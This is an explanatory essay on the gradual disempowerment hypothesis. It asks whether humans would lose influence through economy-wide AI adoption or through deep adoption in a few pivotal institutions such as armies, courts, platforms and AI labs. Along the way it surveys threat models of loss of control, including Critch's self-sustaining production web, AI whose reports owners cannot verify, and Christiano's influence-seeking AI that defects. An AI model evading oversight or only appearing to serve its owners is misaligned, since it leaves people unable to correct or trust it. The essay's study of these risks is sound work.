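# Gradual disempowerment through a few pivotal institutions or through economy-wide AI adoption

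## What gradual disempowerment is and what "adoption" means in it

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government little by little, as AI systems take over work and decisions that used to need humans. It involves no sudden takeover and doesn't require any AI system to seek power or deceive anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) set out the idea under that name. Until then, most discussion of catastrophic risk from AI had concerned either deliberate misuse, such as making new bioweapons, or AI systems that abruptly turn against their makers. A shorter version of the paper, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), came out that July at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, and describes the end point as "an effectively irreversible loss of human influence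 over crucial societal systems".

Two different scenarios fit this description. In one, AI spreads through most workplaces until human labour hardly matters. In the other, a handful of institutions (AI companies, large banks, armies, online platforms) hand their decisions to AI while most of the economy changes little. Judging how far the process has gone requires knowing which scenario to look for.

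### The argument in six claims

The word "aligned" usually describes an AI system that does what its designers intend. Kulveit and colleagues apply it to whole societal systems, calling an economy or a state aligned if it broadly rewards and produces outcomes that people want.

1. Societal systems such as governments and markets are fairly well aligned with human preferences today, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
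2. Two things keep them aligned. People steer them explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. People also steer them implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If a system comes to rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of steering weaken, and the system may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
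5. The systems affect one another, so that misalignment in one can aggravate misalignment in the rest.
6. If they drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, humans end up disempowered: "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

The argument depends mostly on the second and third claims. Explicit alignment is the familiar kind, as when voters remove a government that has let them down, or a company withdraws a product because shoppers have stopped buying it. Implicit alignment is harder to see because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, nobody has ever lived without it. A state funded mainly by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content, whatever its constitution says, because its revenue depends on their work. It would have much less reason to do so if its revenue came mainly from taxes on AI profits. Elections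 might continue as before, but the state's financial interest in its citizens' welfare would no longer reinforce them.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, said in a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." On this view, Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries largely because free, property-owning people made those states grow. According to the paper, even the worst regimes in history depended on people, which gave people some influence over them and caused the regimes to collapse eventually if they failed to meet basic human needs. A system that runs on AI could survive without meeting those needs.

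Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would push people to hand over so much, because decision-makers who keep humans involved will lose ground to those who do not. In the interview with Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud gives the example of surgery. Once machines operate more safely than people, a hospital that lets a human operate looks irresponsible, even if everyone likes human surgeons. Economists commonly object that people can always find some work at some wage, since even a much weaker worker has a comparative advantage in something. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but replies that employing a slow and unreliable human may be more trouble than the work is worth, just as firms would not bother to hire twelve-year-olds even at a dollar an hour. That reply depends on AI becoming good enough at nearly everything, and Wiblin suspected that mass unemployment could take quite a while to arrive.

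The fourth claim explains why better-behaved AI would not be enough to solve the problem. Duvenaud uses clickbait as an example. Many viewers regret the time they spend on it, and many producers know they are making clickbait, but those who switch to something more worthwhile lose their audience. If every producer had an AI that faithfully followed instructions, the market would still pay for clickbait, and producers would make it more skilfully. Duvenaud considers trustworthy AI advice the biggest reason for hope, since it could help people see what is happening and organise against it. But people can see a bad outcome coming and still fail to coordinate, as they did before the First World War, and governments may not let citizens have AI that helps them organise against the government.

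So gradual disempowerment, which concerns human influence over outcomes, could happen even if every AI system obeyed its operator. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the opposite case, with a framework in which humanity keeps control of the things it cares about even without direct control over AI systems.

The loss can also be relative or absolute. It is relative if, for example, a family's income doubles while the AI-run part of the economy grows a hundredfold. The family is better off, but its spending now has almost no effect on what the economy produces. The loss is absolute if the family can no longer pay for food or housing because AI-run firms outbid it for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues warn that humans might become unable to sustain themselves at all. Relative disempowerment is harder to notice, since the usual measures of living standards would keep rising.

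### Earlier versions of the idea

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, told much of this story six years earlier in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), where he called it "going out with a whimper". He starts from the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. It is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade a voter than to help the voter work out what is true. Machine learning is very good at pursuing measurable goals, so companies, police forces and legislatures get better at hitting their numbers, and the numbers gradually stop tracking what people cared about. For a while people notice and patch the measures. Eventually the patching becomes too complicated for human reasoning, and AI takes that over as well. People do get richer for a time, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

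The second half of the essay is about AI systems that come to seek influence for themselves and then fail or defect together. Kulveit and colleagues do not assume this, so their argument depends less on what goes on inside AI systems and more on what institutions need people for.

A second precursor, from philosophy, is Kasirzadeh (2024), *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. It contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis, in which one superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken a society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance and fabricated media have eroded trust. An AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents then sets off economic crashes,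 riots and wars. This accumulative scenario clearly resembles gradual disempowerment, but it needs a trigger and ends in collapse, whereas a gradually disempowered society could avoid any crash and remain rich and orderly while no longer responding to the people in it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in both accounts the feedback loops only make the danger worse, with no organised resistance to slow it.

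### How widely must AI spread?

In the paper's abstract, Kulveit and colleagues expect humans to lose influence through competitive machine alternatives to them in "almost all societal functions", from economic labour and decision-making to art and companionship. Read literally, this means that a society where AI had replaced people in only a few places would be in no great danger of this kind. But the paper's own examples include security forces and financial markets, where a small number of organisations make the decisions that count. Most countries have one army, and if it no longer needs soldiers who might refuse an order, it makes little difference how many restaurants or building firms use AI.

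Later papers have applied the idea both to widespread AI use and to a single field. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models gradual loss of control as a chain that leads from capable AI to its widespread use, then to the displacement of human workers, and finally to people who cannot afford to live. The chain depends on widespread use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the concept to military AI alone, and adds that even in that field researchers still lack a formal framework that defines it.

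In a 2019 essay, Christiano assumes fairly broad deployment of AI but remarks that if progress were fast enough, the basic problems would be much the same, "just occurring within an AI lab rather than across the world". This is about as direct as the early literature gets in suggesting that broad deployment may be unnecessary. But Christiano gives no argument for it, and the remark concerns a fast transition, which the gradual hypothesis sets aside. Kasirzadeh's account falls somewhere between broad and narrow adoption. The 2040 scenario has AI in every refrigerator, but in the underlying model, disruptions travel along "selective pathways" through particular clusters of institutions.

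Adoption by a few pivotal institutions and adoption across the economy may be stages of one process. In 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, economic and political leaders adopt AI first. A financial firm deploys trading systems that beat human traders, and politicians win elections with the help of AI advisers. These early adopters do well, their competitors copy them, and the practice spreads. Duvenaud expects a slow erosion until AI runs much of the military or people have far weaker ties to the state, and then a faster loss of power, such as a coup. In both accounts, AI enters a few important places early, but neither settles whether the damage could already be irreversible at that point or only after everyone else has followed.

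Gradual disempowerment in the strict sense means that humans in general lose control, including executives and generals. Early adopters of AI gain power, and if a few executives or generals remain firmly in charge of their AI systems, the result is power concentration, in which a small group of humans gains control at the expense of others. The narrower the set of institutions one looks at, the easier it is to confuse the two.

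### Breadth and depth

Much of the confusion comes from using "adoption" to mean two different things. Breadth of adoption is the share of firms, workers or institutions that use AI at all. Depth of integration is how much decision-making authority an institution has handed to AI and how hard it would be to take back.

If every employee at a firm drafts email with an AI assistant, breadth inside the firm is 100%. Depth is close to zero, because each employee reads the draft, changes it and decides whether to send it, and they could all write their own emails if the assistant stopped working tomorrow. A bank might instead have an AI system that sets customers' credit limits without human review. Perhaps a dozen of the bank's staff would ever touch the system, so a survey of its workers would find hardly any AI use, but the system would determine how much a million households can borrow. If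 the bank had also let its credit analysts go, it could not simply switch the system off. Both companies would answer yes to a survey that asked whether they use AI.

The two halves of depth, how much authority AI has and how hard it is to take back, can also vary separately. A bank might let AI set every limit but keep a trained team ready to take over, so AI has a lot of authority that the bank can still take back. The opposite case is more worrying. People remain formally in charge but can't easily regain control, and an organisation chart would not reveal this. 80,000 Hours describes company boards that overrule their AI's advice and see the share price plummet, and officials who do not understand the systems behind key public services well enough to change them. Christiano imagined the extreme version, in which military leaders issue an order and nothing happens.

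Shallow use may still do harm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI that works alone. If the output of those teams systematically departs from the values of people working without AI, and the teams win anyway because they are faster, economically and culturally important work could drift from those values even if a person still holds every job. Broad, shallow use can also become deep through habit. Ten thousand employees who accept whatever the assistant drafts have given up some control over their work, even if no manager ever decided that they should.

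### What the answer changes

Gradual disempowerment might require AI adoption across the whole economy, or deep adoption in a few pivotal institutions might be enough. A pivotal institution here is one whose decisions change outcomes for many others that cannot easily replace or bypass it. No study seems to have tested these two possibilities against each other, so much of the case for either must rest on inference from how particular institutions work.

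If disempowerment requires broad adoption, the right evidence is national statistics such as the share of firms that use AI, the share of income that goes to wages, and the share of tax that comes from workers. Slow diffusion would then delay the danger, and a country where most firms had barely started using AI could reasonably think it had years left to respond. If deep adoption in a few institutions is enough, the same statistics could badly overstate or understate the risk. Adoption might be 90% but consist almost entirely of email drafts, or 10% but include the central bank, the army and the company that trains everyone else's AI. Assessing this second possibility would require a short list of named institutions and, for each, an account of which decisions AI makes there, who can overrule it, and whether anyone could still do the job without it.

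The choice also affects who should monitor the risk. Kasirzadeh argues that accumulating risks call for a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risk across the banking system. That suits a process spread over many sectors. If the danger lies in a dozen organisations, inspectors with access to them would probably learn more than a wide network of statisticians, and the hard part would be getting that access.

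The answer may also differ between human checks, the ways people keep a system responsive to them, such as voting, paying taxes, withholding their labour or refusing orders. A general strike loses its force only when employers across the economy can manage without the strikers, but a soldier's refusal to fire on a crowd stops being effective as soon as one army can do without soldiers.

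## Which human checks fail only under widespread adoption

Every human check works because someone powerful depends on some group of people. We can judge how far AI must spread before a check fails by asking who those people are and how many of them AI would have to replace. Kulveit and colleagues describe most of these dependencies but don't quantify any of them, so we have to infer any threshold from how the check works.

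### Wages and consumer spending

If AI replaces translators, they lose their leverage over translation agencies. They keep some leverage over employers in general, because they can still find jobs in other industries and leave a boss who treats them badly. That option disappears only when AI can also do most of the jobs they might move to, so workers' bargaining power as a whole fails only under broad displacement. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. They think AI could break this pattern because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move into more complex ones, whereas AI may compete for the complex ones too.

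Even a decade of rising wages as AI automates more work would not prove that workers' position was secure. In a simplified model in the same paper, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, AI takes over a growing share of tasks until none are left. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

The change could also be abrupt. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models how firms combine people and machines. Under some conditions, AI replaces people gradually. Under others, the economy has already split into human-only and machine-only firms, and a further improvement in AI can eliminate the human-only firms all at once. Unemployment can also rise slowly and then spike. In one numerical example, AI already scores ten times as high as people on two abilities, and only its ability to coordinate changes. Bargaining power would still fail only if displacement were broad, but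 an economy might go from little displacement to a great deal quickly.

Workers at bottlenecks are an exception. A few thousand dockers or power-grid engineers can bring a country to a halt, so a government will worry more about them than about a much larger number of shop assistants. Automating ports and power stations would weaken the strike as a political weapon long before it threatened most people's wages.

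Consumer demand depends on wages, since most people have money to spend because they work. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70% of US GDP. As long as households do most of the buying, firms have to make things that households want. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models what happens to this link when AI spreads quickly, and separates the tasks that AI could do from the tasks that firms actually give it. The fraction of automatable tasks that firms have automated by time $t$ follows a logistic curve, which in its standard form is

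$$d_t = \frac{\bar{d}}{1 + e^{-\kappa (t - t_0)}}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the long-run ceiling, $t_0$ the midpoint and $\kappa$ the speed of diffusion. If AI could do 60% of all tasks but firms had automated only a tenth of those, people would have lost 6% of tasks. The model's outcome depends heavily on $\kappa$, because institutions have time to absorb the spiral of lost jobs and falling demand if diffusion is slow but may not if it is fast.

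A government could keep demand up by paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens who live on these payments depend on the state and no longer have economic influence over it. Redistribution would sustain consumer demand only if people could still hold the government to account by other means.

Drago and Laine (2025) base their argument in *The Intelligence Curse* on AI displacing workers across the economy. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in money through work and taxes, and people can threaten their hold on power through votes or revolt. AI that replaces labour removes the first reason. This is a good answer to the common reply that some jobs are safe because customers will always prefer a human. Parents may well still prefer human teachers, but a government that expects no return from educated citizens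 has little reason to fund schools, and parents without wages cannot pay for them.

The argument requires broad displacement, which can happen without broad adoption. Drago and Laine imagine a few AI companies that sell to everyone and also move into other industries, while businesses that served ordinary people, such as cafés, gradually close. Surveys would not count a bankrupt café as an AI user. Most workers could lose their bargaining power even if only a minority of firms had adopted AI, provided those firms produced most of the economy's output.

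A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the scenario in *The Intelligence Curse* seems to assume AI progress will stop exactly when AI can do every job but is not yet dangerous, leaving a handful of owners with roughly equal systems in a stable arrangement. Jedlička has nearly the opposite worry about gradual scenarios, that they take uninterrupted technological progress for granted. The commenter's objection seriously weakens the case for a stable end state, but it weakens the claim about incentives less, because those incentives would start to operate well before that point.

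### The tax base and the evidence from oil states

Taxes may be different, because a government depends on its taxpayers only until it has another source of money, and one very profitable industry could be enough. Political scientists call a country in this position a rentier state. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, quotes Hazem Beblawi's widely used definition, in which the money comes from foreigners, goes directly to the state, and "only a few" people take part in generating it. Oil fits well, since pumping it takes little labour. Oil states therefore offer a partial test of whether a narrow sector can free a government from depending on its people.

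Ross describes several ways oil wealth might hinder democracy. A government with oil money can tax people lightly, so that they demand less say in return. It can buy loyalty with public spending, stop independent groups from forming, or pay for more soldiers and police. Growth based on oil may also fail to produce the education and specialised jobs that tend to make people push for democracy.

Ross tested the link with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, with 2,183 yearly observations in the basic model. The model estimated how a country's score on a scale from 0 (most authoritarian) to 10 (most democratic) related to its fuel exports as a percentage of GDP five years earlier. It controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD group of mostly rich countries, the country's own earlier democracy score, and the year. Each additional percentage point of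 fuel exports was associated with a score 0.035 points lower. Kuwait's fuel exports were 46% of GDP, which implies a score about 1.6 points lower. The pattern held outside the Middle East, and other minerals had a similar effect, but other commodities did not. The lack of an effect for other commodities fits the theory, because farming employs many more people for the same export value and its revenue mostly goes to private sellers.

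Oil countries differ from other countries in many ways besides oil, which makes oil's effect hard to isolate. Statisticians often address this problem with fixed effects, which remove whatever is constant about each country, so the estimate comes from changes within countries over time. Ross reports in a footnote that the oil result is no longer statistically significant with fixed effects.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) made this the centre of their challenge in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*. They followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800. Of 53 resource-reliant countries, only eight showed the pattern that a resource curse would predict. Nineteen showed the opposite, and the results for the other 26 were inconclusive. In a fixed-effects model covering 163 countries, oil income had a small positive association with democracy.

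Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and argued that the long time span hid a change around 1980. Before the 1970s, foreign oil companies kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts, and by one estimate they cite, the state's share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it democratised at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Andersen and Ross also object to judging oil countries only against their own past, because many became somewhat more democratic while the rest of the world moved much further.

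The size of the effect depends on the year chosen for the break. With a break in 1980, an increase in oil income of $2,618 per person (one standard deviation) lowers a country's democracy score by about one point out of 100 over five years. With a break in 1984, it lowers the score by 4.7 points. Oil explains only roughly 3% of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984. Andersen and Ross admit that they cannot prove that nationalisation caused the change. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent used several time-series methods and three measures of democracy and civil rights, and found no robust long-run effect of oil income.

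The timing is probably the most useful part of this for AI. If Andersen and Ross are right, an industry with few workers weakened the tax check only after the government gained control of the profits. A finance ministry would still need to tax wage earners if the profits of AI companies stayed with shareholders or went abroad. Drago and Laine suggest watching where government revenue comes from. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of it in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

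The evidence is also more about dictatorships surviving than democracies falling. Andersen and Ross cite other research in which oil income helps autocracies last but has no average effect on existing democracies. Results vary widely even among autocracies. Drago and Laine quote Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which gives rulers a reason to spend money on the public.

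Oil states also sell mostly to foreigners, whereas AI companies that sell to households at home need those households to have incomes. A country that exports AI services would be closer to a rentier state. But oil states still need human soldiers and clerks, whom AI might replace, so the comparison may understate AI's effect. The evidence makes it plausible, but doesn't establish, that a narrow sector could weaken the tax check without most people losing their jobs, especially where democracy is already weak.

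### Industries that supply only one another

AI might take over only a few industries that could keep each other running. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, calls this a "production web". Automated companies in materials, construction, real estate and utilities trade with robot factories that can build almost anything, and together they need nothing from outside. Workers have no leverage over this network because it employs no people, and consumers have no leverage because its companies can sell to each other. Both would lack leverage no matter how many people still had jobs in the rest of the economy.

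In *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks, Critch and Russell (2023) give a similar account that adds freight and logistics, and they suggest that "a few industries" could form the loop. The process starts while AI is still helpful to its users. Companies automate to work faster, then prefer to deal with other fast companies, since a firm that can settle a contract in seconds does not want to wait a week for a human negotiator. This preference gradually closes the loop. People fail to agree on when to slow down, and eventually the companies have no economic reason to protect human well-being.

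Critch tells the story three ways. In one, software replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first. In the third, banks automate to keep up instead of being bypassed. All three end the same way because competition pushes in the same direction no matter who takes each step. On this view, fixing one company or one AI system would not be enough.

The story is a weaker argument for narrow adoption than the idea behind it, though, because in every version the software first spreads through nearly every industry. In Critch and Russell's version, almost all companies either fail or become fully automated before the web appears. Neither text explains how a closed loop would form in an economy that otherwise still relied on people. A few very rich companies might build one deliberately, but the competitive pressure in the story works through broad adoption.

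A closed loop would also still need land and legal permission, and if officials and soldiers were human, they could tax it or shut it down. Critch and Russell answer that people may come to depend on it too heavily to try, like ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the trees. This check therefore fails only if the industries stop needing people and people cannot manage without the industries. Every household could come to depend this heavily on a few utilities and logistics companies while most other firms had barely used AI.

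### Soldiers, officials and courts

The case that AI adoption in a few high-stakes settings could disempower people is strongest for armies and police. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if a government does too much harm to the population from which it recruits its security forces, those forces may overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders, and such refusals have decided some uprisings. They are a small part of any workforce, and a government would not have to replace all of them. It would need only enough reliable machines to hold the capital and deter the remaining human units.

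Drago and Laine's argument starts from labour but also relies on this check. They accept that the threat of revolt has made some oil-rich autocrats generous, but they expect AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to remove that threat.

Automated force could also weaken other checks, including those that would otherwise fail only under widespread adoption. Strikes, lawsuits and elections work only while the state tolerates them or cannot crush them. A government with an automated army could ban strikes and ignore judges even if AI had replaced no civilian workers.

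A government with an automated army would still need civilian workers. It could imprison strikers, but frightened engineers and nurses work badly, and a government that depends on taxes would lose revenue. People would lose the power to remove the government but keep some power to make bad government expensive, so they would not be fully disempowered. An automated army would be more dangerous if the government's revenue also did not come from the population, and both conditions could arise in a small number of institutions.

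Officials are harder to replace than soldiers in one respect, because their discretion is spread over thousands of tax offices, schools and benefit agencies. AI would have to spread widely within government before that discretion disappeared. But these offices all belong to the state, and one shared system for deciding benefit claims could remove the discretion of every local benefit office at once. AI adoption in private firms hardly affects this check. Human officials can restrain rulers because they may defy orders out of personal conviction. Kulveit and colleagues observe that rulers would have good reasons to replace them, since AI systems that work as intended do not defy orders in this way, take bribes or build power bases of their own.

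Courts could fail by either route. A single law could let AI decide a whole class of cases, leaving no human judge to protect citizens from the state in those cases. Or AI could draft so much legislation and so many contracts that people could no longer follow the law without its help. The second route depends on habits across the legal profession, and it could undermine human judges even while they kept their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues discuss both possibilities without weighing them against each other. Which one matters more probably differs between countries, depending on how easily the legislature can change the courts.

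### Culture and the direction of AI development

Kulveit and colleagues argue that cultural ideas and practices need people to carry them on, so those that ruined a community tended to die out with it. This rough safeguard would disappear completely only if AI produced, spread and consumed a large share of culture, which would take very broad adoption.

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) separates three things that AI can take over: producing culture, selecting what people see, and taking part in culture as a companion or conversation partner. AI can displace human writers and musicians only by winning a large share of their audience, and human company only by entering millions of private lives. Selection doesn't require such wide adoption, because a few platforms can change what everyone sees by changing how they rank posts, even if people write every post. Sahoo also says that recommendation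 algorithms have already shifted election results, a strong claim that experiments on people's feeds could test better.

An index that averages several measures of human influence is least reliable when the danger lies in only one of them. Sahoo proposes an index of human influence over culture that is a weighted sum of four scores, for production, selection, participation and diversity. Suppose the four had equal weight, and people scored 0.1 on selection and 0.9 on the other three. The index would still be 0.7, so a country could look fairly healthy while a few ranking systems determined what its citizens read.

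A small source can also have a wide effect on culture. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to show an emotionally volatile personality and called itself Sydney. Users shared the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models without anybody planning it. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies then took on the same personality after a few lines of prompting, though they consider the harm small.

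Human influence over the direction of AI development depends on even fewer organisations. Staff at AI companies can object to a project or resign, and this matters as long as the company needs them to do its research. If AI took over the research, that check would fail regardless of how much AI the rest of the economy used. In a small version of this step in Critch's story, one company's engineering software learns to upgrade the management software that all the other companies rely on. Without that check, customers and voters would keep whatever influence they had but lose the help of insiders who understood what the company was doing.

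### When the owners lose control as well

The main objection to all the narrow routes is that somebody owns the machines, so the result may only be power concentration. Much of *The Intelligence Curse* is about this, since Drago and Laine expect the powerful to be mostly human, at least for a while. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper that defends a corporate form for AI agents, also says there is a good chance that the returns from AI will go to the few companies that develop and own it. It treats other kinds of disempowerment as less of a concern because people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But that power depends on courts, officials and soldiers enforcing election results.

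Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment more strictly, as humanity's loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course with no realistic way to get it back. Delegation alone does not qualify, because people may still hold effective decision rights, have an alternative to the AI, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement.

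Narrow adoption could meet this condition if the owners became unable to evaluate what their systems were doing. An investor can check whether an AI-run fund made money, but would find it much harder to check whether the same AI's lobbying, hiring and research over ten years served the investor's interests, especially if AI also wrote the reports. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to become too fast, large and complex for close human oversight. In Critch's story, even worried board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving humanity or "merely appeasing" it.

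Owners might also understand the problem but be unable to act without putting their company at a disadvantage. Critics of the production web asked why a company whose AI was loyal to its shareholders would ever stop serving them. Critch replied that the AI would follow instructions throughout, but the board itself would give up its regular meetings with the automated chief executive because they slowed the company down. Every board would prefer that all companies slow down, but none would dare to do it alone.

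Losing control through competition requires rivals. An owner without serious competitors could stop its AI systems for a month and lose little. Putting AI under one company or government therefore seems to make this kind of loss less likely, but dictatorship more likely. A dozen closely matched banks or armies could all lose control together, even though each would have kept it if it had no rivals.

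When power is concentrated, some humans remain in control as long as the owners of AI systems can judge the results, keep people who could do the work by other means, and survive switching a system off. A dictator who wants to hold a city can see whether the city is quiet. If the automated police obey and the dictator can replace them, a human is still in charge, however terrible that is for everyone else. That control may not last, because a ruler who dismisses every competent officer and official will eventually have nobody to run the country if the machines fail or stop obeying.

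For people outside the ruling group, daily life might feel much the same whether or not the owners can direct their AI systems. But if the owners can, people can still persuade, sue or overthrow them, and a successor could use the same power better. If the owners cannot, replacing them achieves very little. Narrow adoption therefore leads to power concentration by default, and to human disempowerment only if the owners also lose control of their systems.

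The checks divide roughly as follows. Only the tax base has had anything like a statistical test, and that test used oil.

| Human check | How widely must AI spread? | What AI would have to replace | Main complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' bargaining power | Needs breadth | Most of the jobs to which people could move | Strikes at ports or power stations could lose their force much earlier |
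| Consumer demand | Needs breadth | Most of the work from which households earn their income | State payments could keep demand up but make people dependent on the state |
| Tax base | Disputed | Either most taxable wages, or the government's need for them | Studies of oil states conflict, and the effect may depend on who captures the profits |
| Soldiers' discretion | Needs a few institutions | Enough of the army and police to defeat the rest | A government may still need civilian workers |
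| Officials' discretion | Needs a few institutions | Human judgement across government offices | There are many offices, but a shared system could cover them all |
| Courts | Disputed | Either judges, or people's ability to understand the law unaided | One law could replace judges, whereas unreadable law would take widespread use |
| Selection of culture | Needs a few institutions | Human choices about what large platforms show | Replacing human creators and companions would need breadth |
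| Direction of AI development | Needs a few institutions | Researchers at the leading AI companies | Customers and voters would keep some influence |

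## How to tell which institutions are pivotal

The claim that AI in a few pivotal institutions could be enough for gradual disempowerment is hard to test without knowing which institutions those are. An institution is pivotal if others cannot easily replace or bypass it. Most people would count the army as pivotal but not a café. A supermarket chain whose sales equal 4% of GDP, or a little-known software supplier, is harder to classify. Nobody seems to have designed a test for this purpose, but economists, bank regulators and voting theorists have each developed a measure of something similar, and these measures don't always identify the same institutions.

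### Size

*The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) showed that when a few firms are enormous, their individual good and bad years can noticeably change an economy's total output. Economists had long had a good reason to ignore individual firms when explaining booms and recessions. They reasoned that in an economy with millions of firms, one firm's bad year, caused by a strike for example, will usually coincide with another's good year, caused perhaps by a successful product, so the total should barely move.

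In the simplest version of the model, every firm's growth rate is equally volatile, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and no firm's luck depends on another's. The volatility of GDP growth is then

$$\sigma_{GDP} = \sigma h, \qquad h = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{S_i}{Y}\right)^2}$$

where $S_i$ is the sales of firm $i$ and $Y$ is GDP. Squaring the shares gives large firms far more weight than small ones. A firm with sales worth 4% of GDP adds 0.0016 to the sum. Forty firms with 0.1% each sell just as much between them but add only 0.00004.

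In an economy of a million equal firms, $h$ is one divided by the square root of a million, or 0.1%. Gabaix estimates that the 100 largest US firms have a volatility of about 12% a year. If all million firms were that volatile, GDP would fluctuate by only 0.012% a year, when the real figure is around 1%. In the US economy of 2008, $h$ was 5.3%, which implies that productivity has a volatility of 0.63%. People work more and firms use more capital when productivity is high, so Gabaix multiplies the 0.63% by 2.6 to get a GDP volatility of 1.7%. The United States depends less on its largest firms than most countries do. The average $h$ across countries was 22%, which implies a GDP volatility of 6.8%.

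There is also some direct evidence for this. Sales of the 100 largest US firms averaged 29% of GDP, and changes specific to each firm appear to explain about a third of the variation in US output growth. But large firms may do well because the economy is doing well, rather than the reverse. To isolate the changes specific to each firm, Gabaix subtracts the average growth of large firms from each firm's growth. This works if economy-wide shocks affect large firms in much the same way, which is plausible but not certain.

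Gabaix notes that if Walmart doubles its number of supermarkets, its growth does not become steadier, because the new shops are exposed to the same company-wide shocks as the old ones. Separate firms that all let the same AI system set their prices or approve their loans could be in a similar position, because they would tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose the growth rates of any two of the million equal firms had a correlation of just 0.01. Total volatility would then be roughly 12% times the square root of 0.01, or 1.2%, which is a hundred times the figure for independent firms of the same size. This extension to AI is an inference and not part of Gabaix's argument, but it suggests looking at who supplies the AI as well as who uses it.

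Size is a reasonable way to find candidates in the private economy, but it doesn't help with armies, courts or central banks, which sell little or nothing. It also doesn't show whether customers could easily leave a large firm.

### Position in production

Gabaix's use of sales relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. It concerns what happens to the whole economy when one producer becomes more or less productive:

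$$d\log \text{TFP} = \sum_i \lambda_i \, d\log A_i$$

Here TFP is total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given labour and capital. $A_i$ is the productivity of producer $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is its sales as a share of GDP. If a producer with a share of 4% becomes 1% less productive, the productivity of the whole economy falls by 0.04%. Surprisingly, it makes no difference who buys from whom, so a maker of bolts that every factory needs matters no more than a maker of perfume with the same sales.

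*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) explains why sales can be a poor guide to the damage a large shock would do. Hulten's theorem implies that the same shock to two industries with equal sales would do the same damage, but it is a first-order approximation, so it is accurate for small shocks and can be badly wrong for large ones. For example, Walmart and the electricity industry each have sales of roughly 4% of US GDP, but losing electricity would do more damage, because shoppers could go to other supermarkets if Walmart failed, while hardly anyone can do without electricity.

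The error comes from treating the sales share as fixed. When an essential input becomes scarce, buyers pay much more for it instead of switching to something else, so its share of spending rises. Each further loss then costs more than the one before. For a single shock, the second-order correction amounts to averaging the share before and after:

$$\Delta \log Y \approx \frac{\lambda_{\text{before}} + \lambda_{\text{after}}}{2}\,\Delta \log A$$

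If an electricity industry with a 4% sales share becomes 10% less productive, the estimated fall in output is about 0.4%. If the productivity loss raises that share to 12%, using the average share of 8% increases the estimate to 0.8%. When Baqaee and Farhi made this kind of correction for the oil shocks of the 1970s, the estimated loss rose from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output. In their model of US industries, large negative shocks to oil and gas do more harm than similar shocks to retail trade, even though retail is the bigger industry.

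The correction works in the opposite direction for individual firms. Baqaee and Farhi point out that one firm's failure tends to do less damage than you would expect from its sales, because customers can usually switch to another firm in the same industry. If one of several electricity generators hands its decisions to AI and the AI performs badly, the others can make up much of the shortfall. But if they all use similar AI and it fails everywhere at once, no other generator can make up for it. A group of firms could therefore be pivotal even if no single firm in it is.

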